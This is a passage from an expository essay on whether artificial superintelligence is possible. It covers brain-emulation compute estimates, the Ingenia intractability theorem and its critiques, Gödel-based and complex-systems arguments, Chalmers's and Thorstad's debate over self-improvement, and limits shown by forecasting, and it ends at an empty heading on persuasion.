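No one can record anywhere near all the neurons in a living human brain. Implanted electrodes usually reach up to about 1,000 neurons at a time, and optical methods need genetically altered neurons. Researchers hope to avoid the problem by learning, in small animals, to infer a neuron's activity from its shape and molecules, and then applying the method to dead human tissue. Schons calls this approach speculative. Even if it worked, he expects the first human emulation to combine data from many people rather than copy one person.

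### How much computation is enough?

Carlsmith's central estimate of 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s comes mainly from counting what the brain's parts do. The brain has roughly 10<sup>14</sup> to 10<sup>15</sup> synapses, and each receives a spike every one to ten seconds on average, so synapses receive 10<sup>13</sup> to 10<sup>15</sup> spikes per second in total. At 1 to 100 FLOP per spike received, the total is 10<sup>13</sup> to 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP/s.

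Carlsmith checked this range in other ways, such as scaling up from a part of the brain that programs can roughly match, like the retina. For example, if a program needed 10<sup>13</sup> FLOP/s to match 1% of the brain, matching the whole brain would take 10<sup>15</sup>. He gives this method less weight because the retina may not be typical of the brain and programs don't fully reproduce what it does.

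Another method starts from the brain's energy use, which is about 20 watts. By Landauer's principle, erasing one bit of information at body temperature takes at least 3 × 10<sup>−21</sup> joules, so the brain can erase at most about 7 × 10<sup>21</sup> bits per second. If each FLOP's worth of its work erases at least one bit, the brain does the equivalent of at most about 7 × 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP/s. Carlsmith doesn't consider this argument conclusive. He also mentions a fourth method, based on how much information moves around the brain, but doesn't examine it closely.

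Running a detailed emulation could take far more computation than doing the same tasks some other way. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate on their website that a human-scale emulation would need about 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP/s, and Schons estimates that this would take 20,000 of today's AI chips. The table uses the resulting figure of 5 × 10<sup>14</sup> FLOP/s per chip for the other estimates.

| Estimate | FLOP/s | Chips needed |
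|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith, low end of the main range | 10<sup>13</sup> | 1 |
| Carlsmith, central estimate | 10<sup>15</sup> | 2 |
| Carlsmith, high end of the main range | 10<sup>17</sup> | 200 |
| Human-scale emulation | 10<sup>19</sup> | 20,000 |
| Carlsmith, less than 10% likely to need more | 10<sup>21</sup> | 2 million |

These numbers are very rough. For a mouse brain, the report gives about 10<sup>14</sup> FLOP/s, but its website gives 50 to 100 times as much. The table also understates the importance of memory. An emulation of a human brain would need one to three million gigabytes, and a leading chip holds 288, so storing the model would take roughly 3,500 to 10,000 chips, regardless of their speed.

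Large data centres already have that many chips. In 2024 a team at Fudan University in China simulated 86 billion neurons on 14,000 chips, at 1/120th of normal speed. Five minutes of brain activity took about ten hours to simulate.

But the team had no human connectome. They extrapolated the wiring from a brain scan far too coarse to show individual neurons, and gave each neuron about 600 synapses, five to ten times too few. A faster computer would not have made these guesses more accurate. Schons puts the upper end for a simple model at 10,000 adjustable numbers per neuron. At that figure, a model of a human brain would need nearly 10<sup>15</sup> of them, and nobody has the measurements to set them.

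### Whether anyone needs to copy the brain

Schons compares language models to aeroplanes, which fly without copying a bird's feathers and muscles. Early aircraft designers learned from the shape of birds' wings, but they succeeded by finding out how air produces lift on any wing. The comparison suggests that AI developers can ignore most of neuroscience. They have no comparable theory of intelligence, but gradient descent has produced capable systems without one.

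When AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol in 2016, nobody had a complete map of even a fly's brain. The leading AI systems of 2026 solve research-level mathematics problems, though their developers borrowed only loosely from the brain and used no connectome. The most faithful copies of brains can do only a few of the things that a fly or a worm does.

Trained networks sometimes come to resemble brains. Zanichelli and colleagues describe a network that learned to predict how male flies move and sing during courtship. It had one unit for each of 23 types of visual neuron. When the researchers trained it on flies in which they had silenced one type, they switched off the matching unit. The network was not trained on recordings of neural activity, but its units' responses showed a 35% correlation with those of real neurons. Training on behaviour apparently produced some of the same solutions as evolution.

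The likeness is some evidence that a system can come to work like part of a brain without anyone copying the connections. But it is only partial, and the researchers encouraged it by giving the network units that matched the fly's neurons. It also concerns vision and courtship in an insect, so we can learn little from it about human reasoning.

Gaps in neuroscience are a much greater obstacle to copying a brain than to training a neural network. Copying a brain doesn't require a theory of thought, but it does require knowing which biological details to reproduce. Nobody yet knows whether a faithful emulation must include hormones, neuropeptides or the non-neuronal cells called glia.

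One advantage of copying is that a sufficiently accurate emulation of a human brain would have general intelligence, because the original has it. Training doesn't guarantee this, and today's systems still have uneven abilities, so a sceptic can still claim that only a copy of the brain could match everything a person does. But machines have already matched people at some difficult intellectual work, such as mathematics and Go, without copying a brain.

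## The Ingenia theorem and other claimed proofs of impossibility

Some sceptics claim to have proved that machines will never match people. The most explicit recent attempt is by van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*. They argue that building a human-like or human-level mind by machine learning is computationally intractable, meaning it would take an astronomical amount of time and data. They call their result the Ingenia theorem, after an imaginary engineer, Dr Ingenia.

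Van Rooij and colleagues claim that nobody could, with feasible resources, find a program that behaves like a person. They don't claim that thinking machines are impossible in principle, because they assume that human thought is a form of computation and so such a program must exist. They conclude that any AI system built in the next few decades will be at best a "decoy", something that resembles a mind without being one.

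### Dr Ingenia's problem

Ingenia can collect examples of human behaviour, each pairing a situation with something a person might do in it. A string of *n* binary digits describes each situation. Ingenia must find a program, no longer than some limit *K*, that behaves approximately like a person.

"Approximately" is a very low standard here. If five of 100 possible behaviours are human-like in any given situation, a program that chose at random would succeed 5% of the time. Ingenia's program only has to beat that by a margin that doesn't shrink too fast as situations get longer, such as 1/*n*<sup>2</sup>. Ingenia's method doesn't have to work every time, as long as its chance of success doesn't shrink too fast either.

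Ingenia has other advantages over real engineers. The data contain no errors or bias, a suitable program certainly exists, and Ingenia can use any learning method, including ones nobody has invented yet. Van Rooij and colleagues reason that if the problem is intractable even under these conditions, the real problem must be at least as hard.

### Intractability and reduction

A problem of size *n* is tractable if some method can solve it in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of *n*, such as *n*<sup>3</sup>. If *n* is 100, *n*<sup>3</sup> is a million, and a computer that performs a billion steps per second finishes in a millisecond. The same computer would need about 40 trillion years for a method that takes 2<sup>*n*</sup> steps. Better hardware hardly helps, because a computer 1,000 times faster could increase *n* by only about 10 in the same time.

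Some problems seem hard to solve even though their solutions are easy to check. Quanta Magazine (2023) gives the example of sudoku, where solving a puzzle can mean trying many possibilities. Computer scientists call the class of problems with easily checked solutions NP, and the class of easily solved problems P. Most of them believe that the two classes differ, but nobody has proved it. A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for solving it would give a fast method for every problem in NP. The Ingenia theorem is an NP-hardness result, so it depends on the conjecture that P and NP differ.

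The usual way to show a problem is hard is **reduction**, which means showing that a solution to it would also solve a problem already known to be hard. For example, anyone who can multiply two numbers quickly can square a number quickly, by multiplying it by itself. So if squaring had no fast method, multiplication couldn't have one either.

### The proof step by step

The hard problem in this proof is called Perfect-vs-Chance. You receive strings of binary digits, each labelled 0 or 1, and must decide which of two cases holds. Either an efficient program of at most *k* bits predicts every label correctly, or no program of that length predicts noticeably better than a coin toss. You are promised that one of these is true. Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that the problem is intractable, even though the two cases are so different. Part of the difficulty is that there are more than 2<sup>*k*</sup>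 candidate programs.

The proof then runs as follows:

1. Suppose that a fast method, M, solves Ingenia's problem.
2. Take any case of Perfect-vs-Chance. Treat the strings as situations and the labels as behaviours, and set Ingenia's limit *K* equal to *k*.
3. Run M many times, and test each program it produces on fresh examples.
4. If the best program clearly beats a coin toss, answer "perfect". Otherwise answer "chance".
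5. This procedure is fast and almost always right, so it solves Perfect-vs-Chance. But Perfect-vs-Chance has no fast solution, so M cannot exist.

Suppose M succeeds in one run out of ten, and its successful programs are right 51% of the time. If a perfect program exists, 100 runs will almost certainly include a success, and testing each program on a million fresh examples is plenty to tell 51% from 50%. If no program of that length beats chance, none of M's programs will pass the test.

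### Guerzhoy's objection

Guerzhoy (2024) argues in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* that step 2 is the weak point. M is supposed to learn human behaviour, but the proof applies it to labelled strings that may have nothing to do with people. A method that worked on human behaviour might fail on those strings, in which case it would not solve Perfect-vs-Chance and there would be no contradiction.

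The theorem can therefore mean two things. If M has to learn any pattern whose examples a computer can generate efficiently, the proof is valid, but it shows only that some patterns are infeasible to learn, which computer scientists have known since the 1980s. If M has to learn only human behaviour, the theorem would be important, but van Rooij and colleagues haven't proved it.

Guerzhoy shows the problem by replacing "human behaviour" with "the correct labels for the pictures in ImageNet", a collection of photographs. The mathematics stays the same, so the proof would show that no machine can feasibly learn to classify those pictures, but AlexNet learned to do so in 2012. The proof would even rule out learning to separate dark pictures from bright ones.

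Van Rooij and colleagues place one restriction on the data: a computer must be able to generate the examples efficiently. Guerzhoy notes that van Rooij has treated this restriction as significant, but thinks it excludes far too little. It allows a world in which people answer every question with scrambled nonsense. Real behaviour has much more structure, as when chess players make legal moves.

Step 2 has a further gap. Setting *K* equal to *k* means Ingenia must find a program no longer than the limit in Perfect-vs-Chance. An engineer with plenty of memory could accept a much longer program, and this reduction doesn't show that finding one is hard. Cryptography gives good reasons to think some patterns defeat programs of any feasible length, but again these needn't be patterns in human behaviour.

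A defender could reply that human behaviour includes some of those patterns, because people can follow algorithms that thoroughly scramble their inputs. Guerzhoy answers that people usually need pen and paper for this, and the problem may become easier if the data include their written working. The data might also include the algorithm itself, and a model trained on it could run it. Failing to predict a message encoded with a secret random key does not indicate low intelligence, because no person could predict it either.

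Guerzhoy doesn't claim to have proved that human behaviour is learnable. His critique appeared in 2026 in *Computational Brain & Behavior*, the journal that had published the theorem. Van Rooij and Guest still criticise the use of AI in cognitive science. According to an article from Radboud University, they compare it with tide tables, which people used to predict the tides long before anyone could explain them. The comparison supports their view that a successful model need not explain the mind, but it also suggests that a machine could perform well without explaining it.

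### Hard in general, often easy in practice

Intractability results usually concern the worst case. They show that no fast method solves every instance of a problem, but most instances people care about may still be easy.

The standard example is satisfiability, or SAT, the problem of deciding whether a set of conditions can all be true at once. Suppose a host wants Ann or Bob at dinner, must invite Cat if Ann comes, and can't have Bob and Cat together. Inviting Ann and Cat works. With three potential guests there are eight possible lists, but with 100 there are 2<sup>100</sup>.

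If every condition involves at most two guests, as here, the problem is always tractable, because each decision forces others and the host can follow the chain. With three guests per condition it is NP-hard, but randomly generated cases tend to be difficult only with about 4.3 conditions per guest. Engineers routinely solve cases with hundreds of thousands of variables when they check chip designs, because real designs have regularities that the software uses.

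Guerzhoy compares the Ingenia theorem to calling a particular SAT problem intractable merely because SAT is hard in general. Similarly, *Respect the P v NP Problem* (2026), a post on the Computational Complexity blog, describes how AI and other advances have brought most of the benefits that people expected if P turned out to equal NP. Cryptographic codes remain unbroken, but they were designed to be hard to break.

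Whether a pattern is learnable also depends on the learning method. *The subset parity learning problem*, a post on the Alignment Forum, discusses a simple rule that gradient-based learning cannot find in a reasonable time. Under this rule, the answer is "yes" if an odd number of the inputs in a secret subset are 1. A guess at the subset that misses just one of those inputs is still right only half the time, so a nearly correct guess looks no better than a bad one. Yet if there are 100 inputs and no errors in the data, ordinary algebra can find the rule from little more than 100 examples.

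The Ingenia theorem covers every method, so this example doesn't refute it. But it shows why Guerzhoy thinks any repaired proof would have to consider a learner's inductive biases, the built-in tendencies that make it prefer some patterns to others. Networks designed for images learn natural pictures easily because their biases suit such pictures. Nobody has proved that biases suited to human behaviour are impossible to find.

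There is also direct evidence about parts of human behaviour. Silver and colleagues' Go network, trained on human games, predicted more than half of professional moves, while choosing a point at random would usually predict less than 1%. Van Rooij and colleagues could answer that Go has fixed rules and that the difficulty appears only as situations become more complex. However, their theorem doesn't specify the level of complexity at which learning becomes infeasible, so it doesn't show whether ordinary human life exceeds that level.

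### Children and evolution

Children learn to behave like people within a few years, partly by watching and listening to others, and they do far better than chance. If the Ingenia theorem showed that no method could learn human behaviour from feasible amounts of data, it would seem to rule out children learning it too.

One reply is that evolution has already adapted a child's brain to the task. That is true, but it means the right inductive biases make the task feasible, and Ingenia may use any method, including one with such biases built in. Human behaviour is also unusually likely to be learnable, at least by people, because languages and customs that children couldn't pick up would have died out.

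Evolution raises a different problem. Guerzhoy (2026) argues in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* that if no physical process could tractably produce beings with human-level language, the existence of humans would mean that either P equals NP or something exponentially unlikely happened on Earth. He finds it easier to doubt that P differs from NP than to believe in such luck.

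I think there are other options. Intractability describes how difficulty grows as problems get larger, whereas evolution had to succeed only once, at one size. A sceptic could also accept that evolution was lucky, because any civilisation would find that intelligence had evolved on its planet, however rarely that happens. But the case against AI would then depend on intelligence being rare, which the theorem does nothing to show.

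Strictly, the theorem doesn't apply to evolution, because natural selection had no examples of human behaviour to match. For the same reason, it doesn't apply to engineers who use something like natural selection or who copy a brain from its wiring. Van Rooij and colleagues go beyond their theorem when they write that there is no way to automate the creation of minds.

### Imitating people and surpassing them

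Ingenia's program succeeds only when it does something a person might do. A brilliant chess move that no person would play counts as a failure, so a machine could do badly on this test by being better than people. AlphaGo Zero predicted professional players' moves less accurately than a network trained on human games, but it played Go far better.

Even a sound version of the theorem would therefore not rule out a machine that exceeds people by other means. Ruling that out would take a further argument that learning to *succeed* at most tasks is also intractable. Someone could try to adapt the proof by replacing human-like behaviours with good solutions, but Guerzhoy's objection would apply again, because the useful problems might be much easier than the worst ones. A machine can also try things out and learn from the results, which Ingenia's problem doesn't include.

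Van Rooij and colleagues also argue that engineers can't avoid the difficulty by building a mind in parts. If people could build the parts and combine them quickly, they would have a fast way to build the whole mind, which the theorem rules out. But this argument applies only to parts that together produce human-like behaviour. An ASI could combine a theorem prover, a chemist and a negotiator without resembling a human mind.

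### Lucas and Penrose on Gödel's theorem

An older argument is that artificial superintelligence is impossible even in principle. Bui (2025), in *Foundations of Artificial Intelligence Frameworks*, attributes it to the philosopher J. R. Lucas (1961) and to later work by Penrose. The argument starts from Kurt Gödel's 1931 incompleteness theorem about formal systems, which are sets of axioms and rules that a program could use to derive proofs.

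For any such system S that includes basic arithmetic, Gödel showed how to write a statement that in effect means "this statement has no proof in S". If S could prove it, S would have proved something false. So if S is sound, meaning that it proves only truths, the statement is true but S can't prove it. Lucas and Penrose argue that a human mathematician can still see that it is true. They conclude that the mathematician can do something S can't, and that the same reasoning applies to any machine that works like S.

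The best reply is that the mathematician knows only that the statement is true if S is sound. A machine can prove similar conditionals about itself. To know that the statement is true, the mathematician must also know that S is sound. Claiming to know this may be reasonable for a few familiar axioms, but not for a system complicated enough to capture everything a mathematician can work out. Mathematicians also make mistakes, so nobody can simply assume that their reasoning is sound. A mind could therefore be a machine that cannot prove its own reliability.

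People face similar limits. Lucas could not consistently assert the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this sentence", although everyone else can see that it is true. This did not make him less intelligent than other people. Gödel's theorem also doesn't apply to a machine that sometimes makes errors and corrects them, as people do, because such a machine isn't perfectly consistent.

Even if the argument worked, it would identify only a narrow human advantage, and a machine could still outperform people at virtually everything else. It also would not rule out every kind of machine. As Guerzhoy explains, Penrose allows that thinking may be computation in some sense, though not the kind a Turing machine can do. If the brain uses special physics for this kind of computation, engineers might eventually build a device that uses the same physics.

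### Landgrebe and Smith on complex systems

Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, defend an argument from their 2022 book that no machine will ever achieve AGI. They hold that the mind is the product of a complex system that keeps changing, depends on its context and has no stable set of possible states. Computers can run only mathematical models, and Landgrebe and Smith argue that nobody can obtain an adequate model of such a system.

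Their main technical idea is **ergodicity**. A process is ergodic if following one case for long enough gives the same average as looking at many cases at once. Rolling one die a thousand times gives about the same average as rolling a thousand dice once. Landgrebe and Smith illustrate the opposite with a gamble in which each round multiplies a player's money by 1.5 or 0.6, with equal probability. The average across all players grows by 5% per round, but a typical player loses about 5%. After 100 rounds, players who started with $100 average about $13,000 because a few have become enormously rich, while the typical player has about 52 cents.

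Machine learning normally assumes that future data will come from the same distribution as the training data. Landgrebe and Smith argue that human life is non-ergodic and keeps producing situations that earlier data don't represent, so good results in training never guarantee good results later.

That is a limitation, but the lack of a guarantee doesn't mean a system will fail. A doctor facing a new disease has no guarantee either. Non-ergodic processes can also be manageable. In the same gamble, a player who stakes only a quarter of their money each round typically turns $100 into about $186 after 100 rounds. Landgrebe and Smith warn that such simple examples don't carry over to real complex systems, and the gamble's rules do stay fixed. But they would need to show that no learning system can adapt well enough when the rules change.

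They also consider the objection that a computer could simulate the brain's physics. They reply that nobody could find the right equations or measure the starting state of roughly 10<sup>26</sup> interacting particles. They reject any suggestion that the mind is non-physical, and they don't claim that its dynamics would be uncomputable if someone knew them. So although they call AGI impossible, they are arguing that it is infeasible, and they think no future progress will change that.

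The particle count is a good reason not to attempt a perfect physical copy of a brain. But brain emulation aims at much less detail, and machine learning doesn't start with a brain. Landgrebe and Smith say that the human brain responds adequately to non-ergodic processes "without any preparation". If so, a physical system can cope with a changing world without a complete mathematical model of it. They need a separate argument that no artificial system could do the same.

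Landgrebe and Smith offer some evidence from tests of current systems. In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting results on SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks. The company had audited 138 problems that a strong model often failed and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. Several models could also reproduce some of the reference solutions from memory. Leading models scored about 23% on a successor, SWE-bench Pro, when it came out, compared with over 70% for similar models on the older test. Landgrebe and Smith acknowledge that the new tasks were also harder, and that faulty tests don't show that AGI is impossible.

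Landgrebe and Smith do make a testable prediction, that machines will fail on constantly changing problems that are absent from their training data. Taken literally, this is already wrong, because language models can handle long conversations, and almost any long conversation contains sequences of words that nobody has written before. A fairer reading is that machines will fail when the kind of problem is new. ARC-AGI-3 comes closer to testing that, and GPT-6 Astra's scores on it are hard to reconcile with a general inability to handle new situations. The scores don't refute the prediction, though, because the benchmark's small games with fixed rules are much simpler than the open-ended situations Landgrebe and Smith have in mind.

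## Whether there is room above the human level

Even if no proof rules out a machine as intelligent as a person, showing that machines could become much more intelligent than people takes a further argument. Chalmers gave one in 2010. Critics object that each improvement may be harder than the last, and that physics or cost may eventually stop further improvement. These objections count against the possibility of ASI only if improvement would stop close to the human level.

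### Chalmers's argument for going beyond people

Chalmers distinguishes three levels. AI, in his sense, is at least as intelligent as an average person. AI+ is more intelligent than the most intelligent person. AI++ is far beyond that, perhaps as far above the most intelligent person as that person is above a mouse. His argument has three premises:

1. There will be AI.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+.
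3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++.

Each premise assumes that no disaster intervenes and that nobody decides to stop. The arguments from evolution and brain emulation support the first.

The second premise relies on what Chalmers calls an extendible method. A method of making intelligent systems is extendible if people can easily improve it to make more intelligent ones. Biological reproduction makes human-level intelligence but isn't obviously extendible, since parents can't have cleverer children just by getting better at reproducing. Brain emulation has a similar problem. Machine learning looks extendible, because engineers can improve the learning algorithm or train for longer.

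AlphaGo Zero kept improving after it had passed the best human players, because the result of each game gave it something to learn from at any level of play. A system that learned only by imitating human writing might instead improve steadily until it wrote as well as its sources and then stop.

Genewein and colleagues call a broader version of this the Evaluation Problem. To train a system past the human level, developers need a way to score work that is better than any person's, very quickly and across a wide range of tasks, and nobody has one yet. AI could help people check AI's work, but without reliable scores, improvement might stall or even reverse.

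### What happens if each improvement is smaller

The third premise is a more exact version of Good's reasoning about machines that design better machines. Suppose people build a machine that is 10% more intelligent than they are, and it can design one that is 10% more intelligent than itself. If this continues, the 49th generation will be more than 100 times as intelligent as people. This reasoning assumes that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems, which Chalmers calls the **proportionality thesis**.

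The thesis might be false. Chalmers gives the example of a 10% gain that leads to a 5% gain, then 2.5%, and so on. The table compares this with other patterns, each starting from an ability of 1.

| Gain in each generation | Ability after 10 generations | After 100 generations | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% every time | 2.6 | 13,781 | None |
| 10%, 9%, 8.1%: each gain is nine-tenths of the last | 1.9 | 2.65 | 2.65 |
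| 10%, 5%, 2.5%: each gain is half the last | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 10%, 5%, 3.3%, 2.5%: 10% divided by the generation number | 1.3 | 1.7 | None |

In the third row, the machines never get more than about 21% above their starting level. The last row shows that ability can have no limit and still never get far in practice. Reaching 100 would take about 6 × 10<sup>19</sup> generations, which at one generation per second is more than 100 times the age of the universe.

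Chalmers considers diminishing returns perhaps the most serious structural obstacle to his argument, but he finds proportionality plausible. He compares Alan Turing, the mathematician who helped found computer science, with an average person. He suggests that a relatively small difference in design ability let Turing design a computer when the average person would have designed nothing important.

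Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, makes two good criticisms of this example. It comes from the very beginning of computing, when many easy discoveries remained, so it is weak evidence about later generations. It also rests on a confusion between intelligence and skill at design. Some of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was, but they didn't design computers.

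Chalmers himself also raises a problem with measurement. Suppose three machines score 100, 1,000 and 10,000 on some test, a tenfold gain each time. On a logarithmic scale their scores are 2, 3 and 4, so the gains are 50% and then 33%. The same machines therefore show constant returns on one scale and diminishing returns on the other. Chalmers answers that the measure has to fit people's ordinary sense of what counts as a large difference in intelligence, which is reasonable but leaves a lot to judgement.

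Chalmers points out that the case for ASI only requires proportionality to hold for enough generations to reach superintelligence. People could also keep contributing to the design work, so progress wouldn't depend entirely on machines improving themselves.

### Speed, copying and shared learning

Physical differences between computers and brains are another reason to expect room above the human level. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom noted that neurons fire at most about 200 times per second, while the processors of the time ran at about two billion cycles per second, ten million times faster. Signals travel along nerves at up to 120 metres per second, while light travels at 300 million metres per second. In five thousandths of a second, a nerve signal covers at most 60 centimetres and a light signal covers 1,500 kilometres. A computer can therefore be much larger than a brain without its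 parts taking longer to exchange signals.

These figures don't mean that a computer could think ten million times faster than a person. A processor does much less in one cycle than a neuron does each time it fires, since the neuron may combine thousands of inputs first, and billions of neurons work at once. Carlsmith's estimates allow a fairer comparison because they cover the whole brain. On his central estimate, about two of today's AI chips could match the brain's performance, given the right software.

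A computer can also use far more power than the brain's 20 watts. A data centre with a gigawatt supply uses as much power as 50 million brains. Today's chips are less efficient than the brain. If each one needs a kilowatt, including cooling, a gigawatt would run a million chips, which on Carlsmith's central estimate could do the work of about 500,000 brains. That is many more than the tens of thousands of experts in DeepMind's definition of ASI, although the estimate counts only arithmetic.

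Genewein and colleagues list other advantages that grow as computers improve. A language model can take in several books in seconds, and its working memory can be much larger than a person's. Unlike a human mind, a program can be moved to a better computer and copied exactly, including everything it has learned. Training a second surgeon takes about as long as training the first, but a second copy of a surgical program would be ready almost immediately.

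Copies can also share what they learn. If 1,000 copies each spent a day on a different problem and then combined their results, each could benefit from 1,000 days of experience. In practice they might benefit less. Genewein and colleagues note that a record of someone else's actions may not be enough to learn how to act, because it doesn't always show the reasons for those actions. But identical copies can exchange the corrections to their internal numbers, which people can't do.

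These advantages suggest that ASI could be built without making any single machine cleverer than a person. Genewein and colleagues imagine millions or billions of human-level systems, each running orders of magnitude faster than today's. They find it hard to argue that such a group would not be an ASI.

Copies tend to make the same mistakes, which weakens this route. If each of 101 systems answers a certain kind of yes/no question correctly 60% of the time, their majority vote would be right about 98% of the time if their errors were independent, but only 60% of the time if their errors were identical. A million copies of KataGo would all be vulnerable to the same ring of stones. Groups of people benefit from different talents and training, and Genewein and colleagues say it is an open question how far groups of similar AI systems can benefit in the same way. Developers could train copies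 in different specialities, but that might not remove errors that come from their shared design.

Digital machines have disadvantages too. Analog computing, which represents quantities as continuous physical values instead of digits, could in principle use less energy. Genewein and colleagues also discuss an argument by N. Lawrence that people form deep, general ideas partly because they can communicate so little at a time. A machine that could transmit all its information would have less need to summarise, and might never form such general ideas. But models trained on human writing do seem to learn many human abstractions, so the problem may not be severe.

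### Thorstad's objections to rapid growth

Thorstad mainly disputes the claim that self-improving machines will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. He grants, for the sake of argument, that machines may approach human intelligence, and he doesn't claim that an intelligence explosion is physically impossible. His objections therefore concern the speed of progress more than its upper limit, though some apply to the limit too.

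One is that good ideas become harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a pond where the easiest fish to catch go first. In the 1950s, each billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research spending produced more than 40 new drugs approved by the US regulator. By the 2000s it produced less than one. The number of transistors on a chip kept doubling about every two years, a trend known as Moore's law, but between 1971 and 2014 the productivity of the research behind it fell 18-fold. Only enormous increases in spending and staff kept the trend going.

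Genewein and colleagues agree that research gets harder but think AI could compensate. Finding 18 times as many human researchers takes decades of education and hiring. A company might get 18 times as many copies of an artificial researcher running in hours if it diverted existing computers, or in weeks if it had to install new ones. Thorstad would answer that the problems themselves get harder, which would eventually slow down artificial researchers too. Both points can be true, because a large increase in research effort could produce a great deal of progress before the problems became too hard. Nobody knows whether that would be enough to reach ASI.

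Thorstad also argues that a single bottleneck can hold back a whole process. If engineers can speed up 90% of a program's running time without limit, but the other 10% takes as long as before, the program can never run more than ten times faster. AI research includes slow steps of this kind, such as building chip factories and waiting for experiments to finish. But if these steps took 1% of the time instead of 10%, the maximum speed-up would be a hundredfold.

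Thorstad's third objection is that intelligence grows much more slowly than computing power. He cites a survey in which Thompson and colleagues examined chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil exploration. In each field, exponential increases in computing power brought at best linear improvements in results. The number of transistors in the best chips grew by a factor of 33 million between 1972 and 2022, and Thorstad doubts that anyone would call computers 33 million times more intelligent.

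The games are weaker evidence than they look, because the Elo scale is logarithmic. Every 400 points multiplies the stronger player's odds of winning by ten. A program that gains 400 points a year improves linearly in Elo, but its odds against a fixed opponent grow exponentially. The strongest version of AlphaGo Zero was 2,041 points above the program that beat Fan Hui, which in theory gives it odds of about 127,000 to 1. Protein folding and weather prediction support Thorstad better, but some measures of progress in these fields can't grow exponentially for long. The share of protein structures predicted correctly, for example, can't exceed 100%.

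Thorstad's warning about extrapolation is more convincing. A 1960 model fitted the growth of the world's population up to then and implied that the population would become infinite by 2026. Some models of an intelligence explosion have the same mathematical form. In one of Bostrom's, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, has grown a thousandfold after 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months. No physical quantity can become infinite, so growth would have to slow at some point. But population growth slowed only after the population had multiplied several times, and intelligence could likewise rise far above the human level before it levelled off.

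Replies to critics like Thorstad have mostly defended more modest claims. In *Rebooting the Singularity*, Kirk-Giannini and Davidson (2025) separate a strong version of the hypothesis from a weak one, and consider the weak one much better supported and nearly as worrying for safety. They also argue that progress in machine learning makes strong growth plausible. *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?* concludes that the most extreme scenarios are highly improbable but rapid and important self-improvement is credible.

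Thorstad allows that diminishing returns may not seriously threaten research that goes only "a hop, skip or a jump" beyond current knowledge. Whether ASI is that close depends on the definition. A short burst of progress might be enough to produce a system slightly better than the best person in every field. DeepMind's threshold is much further away, and the level Chalmers describes in his mouse comparison is further still.

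### Limits on any intelligence

However machines improve, some limits will apply to them. Genewein and colleagues list six kinds:

- **Physics.** Nothing travels faster than light, erasing information takes energy, and there are limits on how fast matter can compute and how much information a given space can hold.
- **Real time.** A machine can't speed up an experiment on a growing animal or a whole economy, and it may be unable to simulate one accurately enough.
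- **Physical work.** Building things takes time, energy and materials, and some arrangements of matter may be impossible to make.
- **Ignorance.** Measurements are never perfectly accurate, and much of the world is hidden from any observer.
- **Complexity.** Some problems have solutions but would take too long to solve.
- **Logic.** No program can answer certain questions, such as whether an arbitrary program will ever stop.

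The physical limits on computing are extremely high. Bremermann's limit, for example, allows roughly 10<sup>50</sup> bits per second for each kilogram of matter. A brain weighs about 1.4 kilograms and, on Carlsmith's central estimate, does the equivalent of 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP per second. The units differ, and no one knows how to build a computer that comes anywhere near the limit, but a gap of about 35 orders of magnitude makes it very unlikely that the physics of computing stops machines at the human level.

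Ignorance could be a much tighter limit. Suppose the error in a weather forecast doubles every two days. Measuring the atmosphere 1,000 times more accurately would allow about ten more doublings, or 20 more days, before the forecast became useless. Measuring it a million times more accurately would add only about 40 days. A superintelligence could predict the weather better than people do, but it couldn't predict next year's storms without impossibly good measurements.

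Genewein and colleagues admit that their list doesn't show whether an ASI could do particular things, such as cure ageing or simulate a complete human brain. Finding out whether people are already near the limit requires looking at individual tasks.

### A prediction that people are already near the limit

People can already do some tasks as well as they can be done. Any careful adult can learn never to lose at noughts and crosses, so a superintelligence could do no better than draw against them. If enough important tasks were like this, a machine could be far more intelligent than people without being much better at getting things done.

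The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in 2025 that AI is a "normal technology". As part of that argument, they predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading people to act against their own interest. They reasoned that both tasks involve much irreducible uncertainty, and that skilled people already perform close to the best possible level.

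Forecasting shows how such a ceiling works. A common way to grade a forecast is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the result (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't). Lower scores are better. Suppose that, given everything anyone could find out, a candidate has a 70% chance of winning an election. On questions like this, a forecaster who says 70% will average 0.21, and no forecaster, however intelligent, can average less. Someone who says 60% will average 0.22, which is within 5% of the best possible score.

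The weak point is the phrase "everything anyone could find out". A machine that read every local newspaper and compared thousands of past elections might discover that the candidate's chance was 90%. The best possible average would then fall to 0.09, and the person who said 60% would average 0.18. Uncertainty that looks irreducible to people may be partly due to how little they can read. Some of it surely is irreducible, since an accident that nobody could foresee can decide an election, but it is hard to say in advance how much.

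### The evidence from forecasting

An AI system has since won a seasonal Metaculus Cup, an online forecasting tournament open to the public. This first win by an AI is evidence that AI can compete with good human forecasters. It doesn't fully meet the terms of the prediction, because not all of the tournament's questions are geopolitical and not all of its entrants are trained.

Luck also makes a single win hard to interpret. If the two forecasters above answered 50 separate questions, each about an event with a true probability of 70%, the one who always says 60% would still get a better total score than the one who correctly says 70% about 22% of the time. With hundreds of entrants, the winner is likely to be both good and lucky.

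A more convincing test would need many more questions, about 340 for the average difference between these two forecasters to be twice its standard error, a common minimum for ruling out chance. The questions would have to be about geopolitics, and the AI would have to compete against trained forecasters with the same deadlines. If it then won by a margin that mattered to decision-makers, the forecasting half of the prediction would be wrong. A tiny but reliable lead would not be enough, since Narayanan and Kapoor predicted only that AI would not *meaningfully* outperform people.

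### The evidence from persuasion

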